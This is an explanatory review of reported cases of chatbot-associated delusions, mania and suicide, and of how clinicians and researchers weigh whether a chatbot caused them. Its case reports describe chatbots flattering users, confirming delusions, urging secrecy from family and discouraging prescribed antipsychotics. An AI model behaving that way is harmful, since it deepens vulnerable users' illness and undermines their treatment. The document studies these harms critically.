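# Evidence that chatbots harm vulnerable users, and how causation is established

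## Reported harms and what it means to say a chatbot caused them

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. People use them for work and homework, and many turn to them for comfort, company and advice. Since 2023, relatives, journalists, psychiatrists and lawyers have described users who came to harm during or after long exchanges with a chatbot that agreed with them or urged them on.

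Most of the clinical writing concerns delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) sorts the reported delusions by theme. Some users believe they have discovered something new about the world, while others believe the chatbot is a deity, loves them or is spying on them. Other users become manic, with abnormally high mood and energy, little sleep and poor judgement. Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. It may be too broad for many of these cases. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin says the cases his team analysed showed delusional beliefs without the hallucinations or disordered thinking of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia.

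The reports also include self-harm, suicide and violence. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) lists assaults, domestic abuse and stalking that grew out of romantic or paranoid delusions. Dependence, in which a person comes to rely on the chatbot and withdraws from other people, is less dramatic and probably easier to miss. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"* notes that critics dislike the term "AI psychosis" partly because it leaves such harms out. The term comes from the press and is not a diagnosis. "Chatbot-associated" is more careful because it means only that the harm occurred during or after chatbot use. In this literature, a vulnerable user is someone whose illness, age, isolation or crisis makes harm from a conversation more likely, though often nobody recognises the vulnerability until afterwards.

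### Why a chatbot is not like a book

People with psychosis have long worked the media of their day into their delusions, believing that the radio, the television or the internet was sending them secret messages. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) see chatbots as the next example, though they grant one difference: "Books and films do not converse."

A chatbot writes something new for each user, whereas a book is the same for every reader and a social media feed selects from what other people have posted. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), each reply draws on the latest message, the conversation so far, any standing instructions and, in some products, stored facts about the user from earlier conversations. A suspicion that someone types on Monday can therefore shape the answer on Thursday. The chatbot will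 also keep replying long after a friend would have tired of the subject. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites a press report of a man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in such exchanges.

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the truth or the user's interest. In an invented example, Ruth, a 31-year-old bookkeeper with no psychiatric history, tells a chatbot late one night that three invoices this week ended in the same four digits, and asks whether somebody is trying to warn her. A sycophantic chatbot replies that she has a rare eye for patterns and that this can hardly be chance, and offers to help her decode the rest. A better reply would explain that repeated digits are common among hundreds of invoices, and ask how she has been sleeping.

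The tendency comes partly from training. Once a model can predict text, companies have people score its answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well. Dohnány and colleagues point out that raters like to hear what they already believe, so the model learns to validate as well as to help. The company wants the score to reflect what is good for the user, but it measures what pleases a rater at the time.

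In that exchange, the chatbot agreed with Ruth and also offered to decode the other invoices, which added new material to her idea. Augustin and colleagues treat this elaboration as distinct from sycophancy. Ruth then brings her firmer belief back into the conversation, and it shapes the next reply. Dohnány and colleagues compare the resulting loop to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Augustin and colleagues consider this only a metaphor, because a chatbot holds no beliefs and has no delusion of its own to pass on.

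### From a hypothesis to lawsuits and clinical papers

Concern that chatbots could harm users predates the current technology. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, the first chatbot, in the 1960s, and one of its scripts imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements into questions. In 1976 he wrote, as quoted by the McGill Office for Science and Society, that brief exposure to it "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

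The modern discussion starts with Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark. In August 2023 he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He says in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he was working from a gut feeling after trying the programs himself. According to the science-news site PsyPost, he thought that the exchange feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this "cognitive dissonance" might feed delusions in people already disposed to them. Augustin and colleagues identify a second argument in the editorial, which is that hardly any user understands how the system works, and that this leaves room for paranoia. His examples were hypothetical, including one of a person who stays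 up all night with a chatbot, arrives at a plan to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore.

In March 2023 newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man after six weeks of correspondence with a chatbot. That summer a British court heard that another chatbot had encouraged a man who meant to kill the Queen. In October 2024 the press reported that a Florida mother had sued the developers of Character.AI, alleging that the company had marketed an untested product to her son without adequate safeguards. The developers asked the court to dismiss the suit, but a judge let it proceed. Reports multiplied in 2025. That August the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

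By then Østergaard had heard from many users and relatives, and he published a second editorial calling for case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments. He told his university he was "quite certain" that the link was causal, but he called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it. Clinical papers followed, beginning with a case report from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) at the end of 2025. In February 2026 Kumari and Otermans wrote that chatbot psychosis was "no longer just a hypothesis". Four months later Augustin and colleagues wrote that no reported case had established a causal relationship. These statements are compatible because delusions clearly occur during heavy chatbot use, but what the chatbot contributes to them is still disputed.

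### Four explanations of one history

Suppose Ruth's father died in March. By May she was sleeping four hours a night and spending most of the rest of the night talking to a chatbot. In June she became convinced that invoice numbers contained coded warnings of a bank collapse, and in July her sister took her to hospital.

Several explanations fit those dates. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a UCSF article by López González, reports three from Karthik Sarma, one of the doctors behind the UCSF case report. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen the illness in someone who would have become ill anyway. Augustin and colleagues allow for a fourth possibility, that a developing psychosis merely incorporates the chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson similarly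 view "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in a modern form, although they think a chatbot's replies may also raise the risk.

| Explanation | Ruth's year without the chatbot | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot started the illness | She grieves, sleeps badly and stays sane | No early signs before the heavy use |
| It worsened or hastened an illness already coming | She falls ill later, or less severely | Early signs first, then a sharp turn for the worse as use grew |
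| It shaped only the content | She falls ill in June all the same, with a different delusion | Timing and severity typical of patients who never used a chatbot |
| She used it heavily because she was already ill | The illness runs the same course, and she fills the nights with something else | Early signs first, with use rising and falling as the illness did |

Early signs of illness before the heavy use would be evidence against the chatbot having started it, but they would not help decide among the other three explanations. Even if a chatbot changes only the content of a delusion, that can matter, because content can determine whom a deluded person fears and what she does about it. An illness of the same severity could therefore be harmless with one delusion and dangerous with another. Different explanations can also apply to the same patient at different times. Olisaeloka and colleagues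 think it equally plausible that existing vulnerability draws a person into intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

### Cause in general and cause in one person

General causation concerns whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm, for example, whether weeks of agreeable conversation can bring on a delusion in anybody. Specific causation concerns whether it did so in Ruth. Even if such conversations can cause delusions, they may not have caused Ruth's, because some people in her position fall ill without using a chatbot.

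Both questions depend on what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with one that answered differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Ruth had gone to bed instead of using the chatbot, but researchers can compare groups. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a very large study finds 12 new cases of delusion a year per 1,000 heavy users, and 10 per 1,000 among non-users who are otherwise alike. That would establish general causation, but it would not show which two of the twelve became ill because of the chatbot. The chatbot may also have caused more than two cases. If it talked one person per 1,000 out of a delusion, it must have caused three to leave a surplus of two. The surplus would also exclude anyone the chatbot made ill in June instead of October, since the yearly count includes them either way.

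The condition "alike in every other respect" is hard to meet in practice. Ruth was grieving and sleepless, and either could have kept her typing at three in the morning and also pushed her towards psychosis. This is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the heavy use and the harm, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other. Comparing her with people who slept equally badly but used no chatbot would reduce confounding by sleep, but it may overcorrect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's constant availability may itself disturb sleep. If Ruth slept badly because she was chatting, her lost sleep is one of the steps by which the chatbot harmed her, and adjusting for sleep will remove part of the effect being studied. Whether to adjust therefore depends on whether the sleeplessness or the chatting came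 first, and patients and families often cannot say.

Reverse causation is the possibility that the emerging illness causes the heavy chatbot use. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but nobody would say the showers cause the mania. Ruth's first suspicions about the invoices may likewise have sent her to the chatbot for answers. People in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, according to the same scoping review. Similarly, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) warns that lonely people may seek out AI companionship, so loneliness among heavy users doesn't prove that chatbot use made them lonely.

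A link between chatbot use and psychosis may not show which came first. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. AI psychosis was rare overall and most common in people having their first episode. This pattern would be expected if chatbots were tipping healthy people into illness, but also if people who were newly ill, frightened and without a psychiatrist were asking a chatbot what was happening to them. The article's phrase "AI-induced psychosis" implies the first explanation, which the pattern alone does not establish.

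The chatbot and the person's vulnerability can both be causes. Psychiatrists commonly think of psychosis as an illness that outside stress brings on in someone already disposed to it. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that "both can be true": AI can spark the spiral without creating the biological conditions for it. If Ruth would have stayed well without her grief, and also without the chatbot, then both were necessary, and it makes little sense to divide the harm between them by percentage. A user's long history of suicidal thoughts, of the kind OpenAI pointed to, is relevant to how likely the harm was without the chatbot. But it cannot show by itself that the chatbot added nothing, and it might explain why replies that most people would have shrugged off harmed that user.

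### Compared with what?

"Without the chatbot" can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about the evidence are sometimes just making different comparisons. In the invented example, 12 of every 1,000 people who use a sycophantic chatbot fall ill. If 10 in 1,000 similar people would fall ill with no chatbot and nothing in its place, the sycophantic chatbot causes two extra cases per 1,000. If the alternative is a better-behaved chatbot that questions the coded invoices and suggests calling a doctor, and only 7 would fall ill using it, the sycophantic one causes five extra cases. But if these people would otherwise have spent their nights on a web forum full of others who also see codes in numbers, and 14 would have fallen ill there, the sycophantic chatbot prevents two cases.

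All three results could be true at once, because they answer different questions. A psychiatrist who wants to know whether chatbot use itself is harmful needs to compare it with not using a chatbot. Engineers, and plaintiffs who allege missing safeguards, mostly care about the comparison with a safer chatbot the company could have built. A legislator considering a ban for some group needs to know what its members would do instead. Some would use a search engine, and others would face a long wait for therapy. Dohnány and colleagues note that many people turn to chatbots where psychotherapy is hard to get quickly, and they cite users who report that chatbots reduced their suicidal thoughts. Without the chatbot, Ruth might have lain awake alone with the invoices, or she might have phoned her sister in May.

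## Case reports: judging cause in one patient

A case report is a doctor's published account of one patient's history, treatment and outcome. The doctor has examined the patient and can check her story against medical records and relatives' accounts, which a journalist usually cannot do. But the doctor sees only what happened when the patient used the chatbot, and has to infer what would have happened if she hadn't.

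Few doctors have published such cases. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) say they analyze 35 reported instances, but only a handful of the entries in their table are doctors' reports on their own patients. Most are reviews, opinion pieces or studies of therapy apps, and one is an experiment from 2005.

### A woman looking for her dead brother

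The best-known case report, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), comes from UCSF. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, though she had never used a chatbot.

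The patient started using GPT-4o, a model that then ran ChatGPT, after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had left an AI copy of himself for her to find. During a second sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

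Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared on the third, which she took with a sedative at night when she needed it, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked to it at length about a man she liked. Three months after the first episode, and after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, resumed the antipsychotic and recovered within three days.

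### Stopping and starting again

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a patient's symptoms, they check whether the symptoms fade after she stops taking it (dechallenge) and whether they return when she resumes (rechallenge). In a single case, this is the closest anyone can get to seeing how she would have fared without the drug. Her genes, upbringing and medical history are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain why she was ill in one and well in the other.

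Stopping and restarting an exposure can help identify a cause only if little else changes, and in Ms. A's case nearly everything changed together. When she went into hospital, her nights with the chatbot were interrupted, but she also stopped taking the stimulant methylphenidate, started an antipsychotic and got some sleep. Before the relapse, she had resumed her long conversations, restarted the stimulant, stopped the antipsychotic and begun sleeping badly again. The relapse could therefore be read as a positive rechallenge for either the chatbot or the methylphenidate.

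ChatGPT had also moved her automatically to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues judge that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and they take this as some support for the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. That inference is reasonable, but the first conversations could still have mattered, because someone who has once become convinced that her brother is waiting inside a computer may need no further persuasion when she next goes without sleep. The doctors are firmer about the first episode, concluding from the chat logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions. The neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

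Dechallenge is also harder to interpret for conversations than for drugs. A drug leaves the blood at a known rate, so a pharmacologist can estimate roughly how soon its effects should wear off. Nobody knows how long the effects of a persuasive conversation last, so a chatbot may still have caused a delusion that persists for a month after the last message.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a Canadian case with a similar problem. A 19-year-old man already believed that online media were sending him coded messages, and he improved little on antipsychotic tablets. A support worker found that he was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and agreed with him to delete the chat history, turn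 off the chatbot's memory and limit its use. Over about three months his conviction weakened. Because he was now getting his medication reliably and also talking to Noah less, the case cannot show which change helped, though the doctors note that his recovery closely followed his acceptance of the injections. They describe Noah as interfering with his treatment, for which the mechanism is fairly plain, but do not suggest that it started the illness.

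### How drug safety grades a single case

Doctors who monitor medicines have had to judge cause in single patients for decades. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases of suspected drug reactions. When the raters chose between "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful", pairs of raters agreed on 41–57% of the cases. When they answered ten fixed questions and added up the points, agreement rose to 83–92%.

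A total of 9 or more on the Naranjo scale means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". An answer of "don't know" scores 0. The table applies the scale's questions to Ms. A, with the chatbot in place of the drug. The scoring follows the instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference on drug-induced liver injury. Both columns are based on what doctors knew when her case appeared.

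| Question | Yes | No | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the harm appear after the exposure began? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
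| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Did an earlier exposure cause a similar reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the harm? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **+2, possible** | **+5, probable** |

The columns differ only on dechallenge and rechallenge. Under the instructions, improvement after a non-specific treatment earns no point, and a strict rater would count the antipsychotic as non-specific. An ambiguous return of symptoms is scored as "don't know". A generous rater considers only that she got better after stopping and fell ill again after resuming. Both raters give a point for objective evidence because clinicians observed the psychosis directly.

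Other choices could move the total further. If the suspected exposure is a chatbot's flattering agreement rather than chatbot use in general, GPT-5 looks a little like a placebo, and the delusion returned while Ms. A was using it. A rater who accepted that would subtract a point at question 6 and could no longer award two at question 4, lowering the generous total to +2. Under LiverTox's instructions, a susceptibility does not count as an alternative cause, so a rater who thought sleep loss and stimulants only made Ms. A susceptible might answer "no" to question 5 and reach +8. That would be a stretch, because "no" requires a full evaluation that has excluded the alternatives, and she left hospital the first time with bipolar disorder still to rule out. But much of the debate about psychosis is over the line between a susceptibility and a cause, and question 5 also produced the most disagreement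 among the raters in the 1981 study.

This is only an illustration, since nobody has validated the Naranjo scale for conversations, and its question about blood levels makes little sense for them. The scale doesn't transfer well between kinds of drug injury either. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers used it on 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45%. Even when raters agree, they could all be wrong, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge.

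A second widely used system grades cases in words instead of points. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the grades with national drug-safety agencies in an international programme and describes them in *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*. A case is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, the response to stopping the drug makes clinical sense, and disease or other drugs are an unlikely explanation. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. It is "unlikely" if the timing is improbable and something else explains the event. Two other labels cover reports that need more data and reports that nobody can assess. Ms. A's case would be "possible", because her other risk factors could explain the illness.

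It would be hard to grade any chatbot-associated delusion "certain", the top grade. That grade requires plausible timing, a satisfactory rechallenge where necessary, and an event that is objective and specific, such as an immediate allergic reaction to a drug the patient has had before. Delusions have many causes and look much the same whatever the cause. The Uppsala guidance excludes non-specific events from "certain" even when a rechallenge is positive.

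Weak grades are normal for medicines too. *Considering additive effects of polypharmacy* applied the Naranjo scale to 424 adverse events among elderly people in long-term care and rated all but eight "doubtful" or "possible". *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of the reports that the US drug regulator released in 2024. Its three experts also did not agree well enough on a first set of practice cases, and had to settle how to read the criteria before they could start. A grade of "possible" is therefore no particular reason to doubt the chatbot hypothesis, but it gives the hypothesis little support.

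Software makers have borrowed this kind of grading before. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* describes a version in which an event is "definitely related" to the app if it follows use, fits a known response to such programs, and has no reasonable explanation in the user's condition. The second requirement is harder to meet for a chatbot than for an exercise app, because people still dispute whether chatbots cause the harms in question.

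### A first manic episode in Denmark

A Danish report from August 2026 makes a stronger claim than the UCSF one. One of its two authors is the psychiatrist whose 2023 editorial started the modern discussion. The patient was a man in his twenties with no psychiatric history, no family history of mental illness and no drug use apart from light drinking. While writing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He later said, "It felt as though it knew me."

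Over the next four weeks the correspondence developed into a story that he belonged to a secret resistance movement called the Herd, with roots in a force as old as the universe. The movement would help Europe withstand American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT told him the story was true, tied it to events in the news and urged him to keep it from people who did not understand him. About eight weeks before his admission, relatives noticed that he had become elated and unusually talkative. Eventually he spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. He also wrote to several politicians offering help. His family took him to hospital, where doctors detained him.

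The authors admit that they do not know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But they say they fully agree with the patient, who says, "if I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened."

This case offers more evidence about cause than Pierre and colleagues had. The diary upload came about three months before admission, so roughly a month before anybody noticed a change. The patient took no stimulants or other medication, and blood tests found nothing wrong. His smartwatch recorded around eight hours of sleep a night, which weakens the case for sleep loss, a possible explanation in almost every other case. However, his family remembered him sleeping less on the trip where they first saw the change.

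Stress is harder to rule out as a cause. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just been diagnosed with serious illnesses, his thesis was due, and a foot injury had stopped him exercising. Any of this might have helped set off a manic episode. The stress might also explain why he wanted a psychological assessment from a chatbot, which would make it a confounder. Giving the chatbot 200 pages of his diary may even have been an early symptom that nobody recognised.

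His age also matters, because bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and usually of depression, often begins in the late teens or twenties. Nobody has a history of the disorder before their first episode, and many people who develop it know of no affected relative. The lack of a history is therefore evidence against a long-standing illness, but much weaker evidence against one that was just beginning.

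*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes an English case in which parents brought their 13-year-old daughter to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, fluctuating confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast pulse and a low fever, believed she had great powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had assured her that a boy returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, suggested that she had supernatural powers.

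Fever with fluctuating confusion can point to delirium or an inflamed brain, so she went to a children's ward for extensive tests, which found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina nonetheless thinks she probably had a viral infection at the time, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorder. The mania cleared over three weeks of treatment at home with an antipsychotic and, briefly, sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Aquilina concludes that chatbots may trigger or prolong serious illness in combination with other risks. Given the later depression, though, it seems less likely that the chatbot caused her illness than that it hastened or shaped the first episode.

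The Danish patient had no symptoms and was working full time seven months after discharge, but people with bipolar disorder can go much longer than that between episodes. If he has another episode without using a chatbot, the case for an underlying illness will become much stronger. Many healthy years would favour a temporary cause, but they would not show whether that cause was ChatGPT or the hardships he faced that spring.

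His recovery is also hard to interpret. In hospital he kept writing to ChatGPT, which kept confirming his beliefs, yet staff saw his delusions lose intensity, and he left on the fifth day. He had sedatives but never took the prescribed antipsychotic, so that drug cannot explain the improvement. The delusions may have eased without a dechallenge, as they might if a manic episode were running its course. But he later told his doctors that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. An outpatient team found no delusions three weeks after discharge, but the report does not say when the conversations stopped. We therefore cannot safely claim that he recovered despite the chatbot or that he recovered because he gave it up.

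On the Naranjo questions, he would get two points for timing, one for clinical observation, and none for stopping or restarting. The rating then depends on alternative causes. A rater who thinks stress or a first episode of bipolar disorder could have caused this alone would score the case +2, "possible", while one who considers them excluded would score it +5, "probable". The evidence does not exclude them. The report reasonably supports its more cautious conclusion, that chatbots can contribute to severe delusions in people without a psychiatric history. Its authors also agree that this man would otherwise have stayed well, but they cannot know that.

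### Drugs, and a poisoning

In some cases the patient's doctors judged the chatbot to be a secondary cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event and then slept about five hours in six nights. He became convinced that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT wrote to him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked about mania, its reply suggested that his willingness to check in set him apart from people who have it.

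Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to trace. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused. Doctors detained him, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over the following weeks, but by then he was also off the drugs and sleeping normally, and he had taken an antipsychotic for part of that time. He later called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", and nobody can separate the effects of those causes much more precisely.

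*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a similar history in a 41-year-old man who used AI heavily at work. He had previously had psychosis brought on by substances including anabolic steroids and cannabis. According to the summary by Abesadze and colleagues, he had been working longer and longer hours with AI tools, hardly sleeping, and believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of the work. The chatbot might have harmed him just by keeping him awake, whatever it said.

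One case includes a laboratory result. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to hospital saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. After reading about the dangers of table salt and consulting ChatGPT, he had used sodium bromide instead for three months. Bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and was once a common cause of psychiatric admissions. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic, and was still well off the antipsychotic two weeks after discharge.

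As a reaction to bromide, this case scores about +8 on the Naranjo scale. It would be "definite" if the paranoia had returned on a second exposure, but exposing him again to find out would be unethical. The blood test established what made him psychotic, but not why he ate bromide. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and they suspect that the answer concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man was determined to remove chloride from his diet and might also have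 found bromide with a search engine.

The bromide case therefore has the strongest evidence of physical cause but some of the weakest evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The mechanism is also different, because sodium bromide would have poisoned the patient without any flattery from the chatbot or any prior delusion.

### What a chat log adds to a patient's memory

People recovering from psychosis are poor witnesses to the weeks before it. They may have slept little and believed extraordinary things, and they often learn what "AI psychosis" is supposed to look like before anyone interviews them. The Danish patient told emergency staff that some of his ideas had come up in correspondence with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued it. About six months after discharge, he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the whole chat log only after that. The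 log showed the grandiosity of his beliefs much more clearly than the hospital interviews had, and the doctors settled on mania as the diagnosis.

A log can also show who introduced an idea. Ms. A's log shows that she raised the possibility of a digital brother and pushed the chatbot to play along, and that it sometimes resisted. If she had only remembered that "ChatGPT told me he was there", her account would have left out both facts. It would also have left out when each reassurance came, which matters for judging whether her conviction grew before or after the chatbot agreed. In Shah and Morrin's case, the transcript begins after the patient took drugs, so those conversations cannot have led him to take them that night. The transcript also includes sensible advice that a relative might never have heard about, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

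Chat logs are also incomplete. Shah and Morrin found no sign that their patient had asked for such supportive answers, but note that he could have done so in a separate chat they did not have. Logs also don't record what the person was doing between messages. Most importantly, they contain only the replies the chatbot gave. Their patient later put the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This hints that another answer was available, but it cannot show whether he would have followed that advice while euphoric and barely sleeping.

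### What no single case can show

One well-documented case can disprove a sweeping claim. Whatever caused his illness, the Danish student is a counterexample to the claim that chatbot-associated delusions occur only in people with a psychiatric record. A single case can also reveal a route to harm that nobody had thought to look for, as the bromide poisoning did.

A single case report cannot show how often the harm happens, because it contains no count of the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. It also cannot rule out coincidence. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some will have a first episode of psychosis during a month of heavy use even if the two are unconnected. Their histories might read much like the ones above.

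Selective publication makes this harder to judge. Pierre has seen a handful of these patients, according to López González. Doctors tend to write up the cases with a striking story and a chat log to quote. A patient whose chatbot told her to call a doctor, and who then did, is unlikely to appear in a journal.

Grading does not remove these limits. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says its categories cannot prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed to an event. The Centre typically needs more than one report to identify a safety signal, as it explains in *Clinical assessment*. It then judges the reports together, using considerations that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, such as whether the harm follows the exposure, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether different observers in different places find the same thing.

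## Collections of cases from news, support groups and patient records

With enough cases, researchers can look for patterns, such as which harms recur and when they began. But journalists pick newsworthy cases, support groups hear from people who want to talk, and hospital notes contain only what busy staff thought worth recording. If the people in a collection differ from those left out, the collection has selection bias, and adding more cases gathered the same way will not remove it.

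Recall bias affects what people remember when asked. Suppose that in May, Ruth's sister worried about the late-night typing, the bereavement and the lost sleep. If she reads an article about chatbots and delusions in September, she may then remember the typing vividly and think less about the other two.

### 71 news articles about 36 cases

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 36 separate cases described in 71 news articles. The researchers found the articles by searching Google News for combinations of terms such as "ChatGPT" and "psychosis" and screening the first 100 results for each query. Two coders recorded what each article reported about the person, the chatbot, the outcome and the evidence. They did not check these reports against medical or court records, because the study was about the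 news coverage.

Death by suicide was the most common outcome, reported in 35 of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, while 12 reported a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The abstract refers to these 61 articles as cases, but the whole review included only 36 cases, so the percentages are shares of articles, not cases.

Suicide can account for a much larger share of articles than of people harmed. Suppose ten people came to harm. One died by suicide, the family sued, and twelve articles followed. The other nine went to hospital and got one article each. Suicide then accounts for 12 of the 21 articles (57%) but only one of the ten people. Chung and colleagues also found that 57% of articles were about suicide, but their tables do not show how many people those 35 articles describe.

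Even a count of people would reflect what editors choose to print. *Suicide in the press*, a study of three Italian newspapers, found that minors accounted for 11.5% of the suicides reported but less than 2% of all suicides. Adolescent deaths also received more articles each than adult deaths. Among the chatbot articles, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults, but this doesn't show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers.

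Lawsuits probably increase the imbalance. Chung and colleagues recorded a lawsuit in 42 of the 45 articles they coded for legal action. They note that a lawsuit gives journalists a ready narrative and documents to quote. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in eight, and a police or medical document in one. A chat log can be good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it cannot confirm a diagnosis.

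The most common wording was "alleged", used in 33 of 61 articles, while only five wrote "caused", although the researchers had expected many articles to make causal claims that went beyond their evidence. The articles' omissions are a bigger problem. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation, and 38 gave no usable information about the person's psychiatric history, so readers of those 38 cannot tell whether the illness was new.

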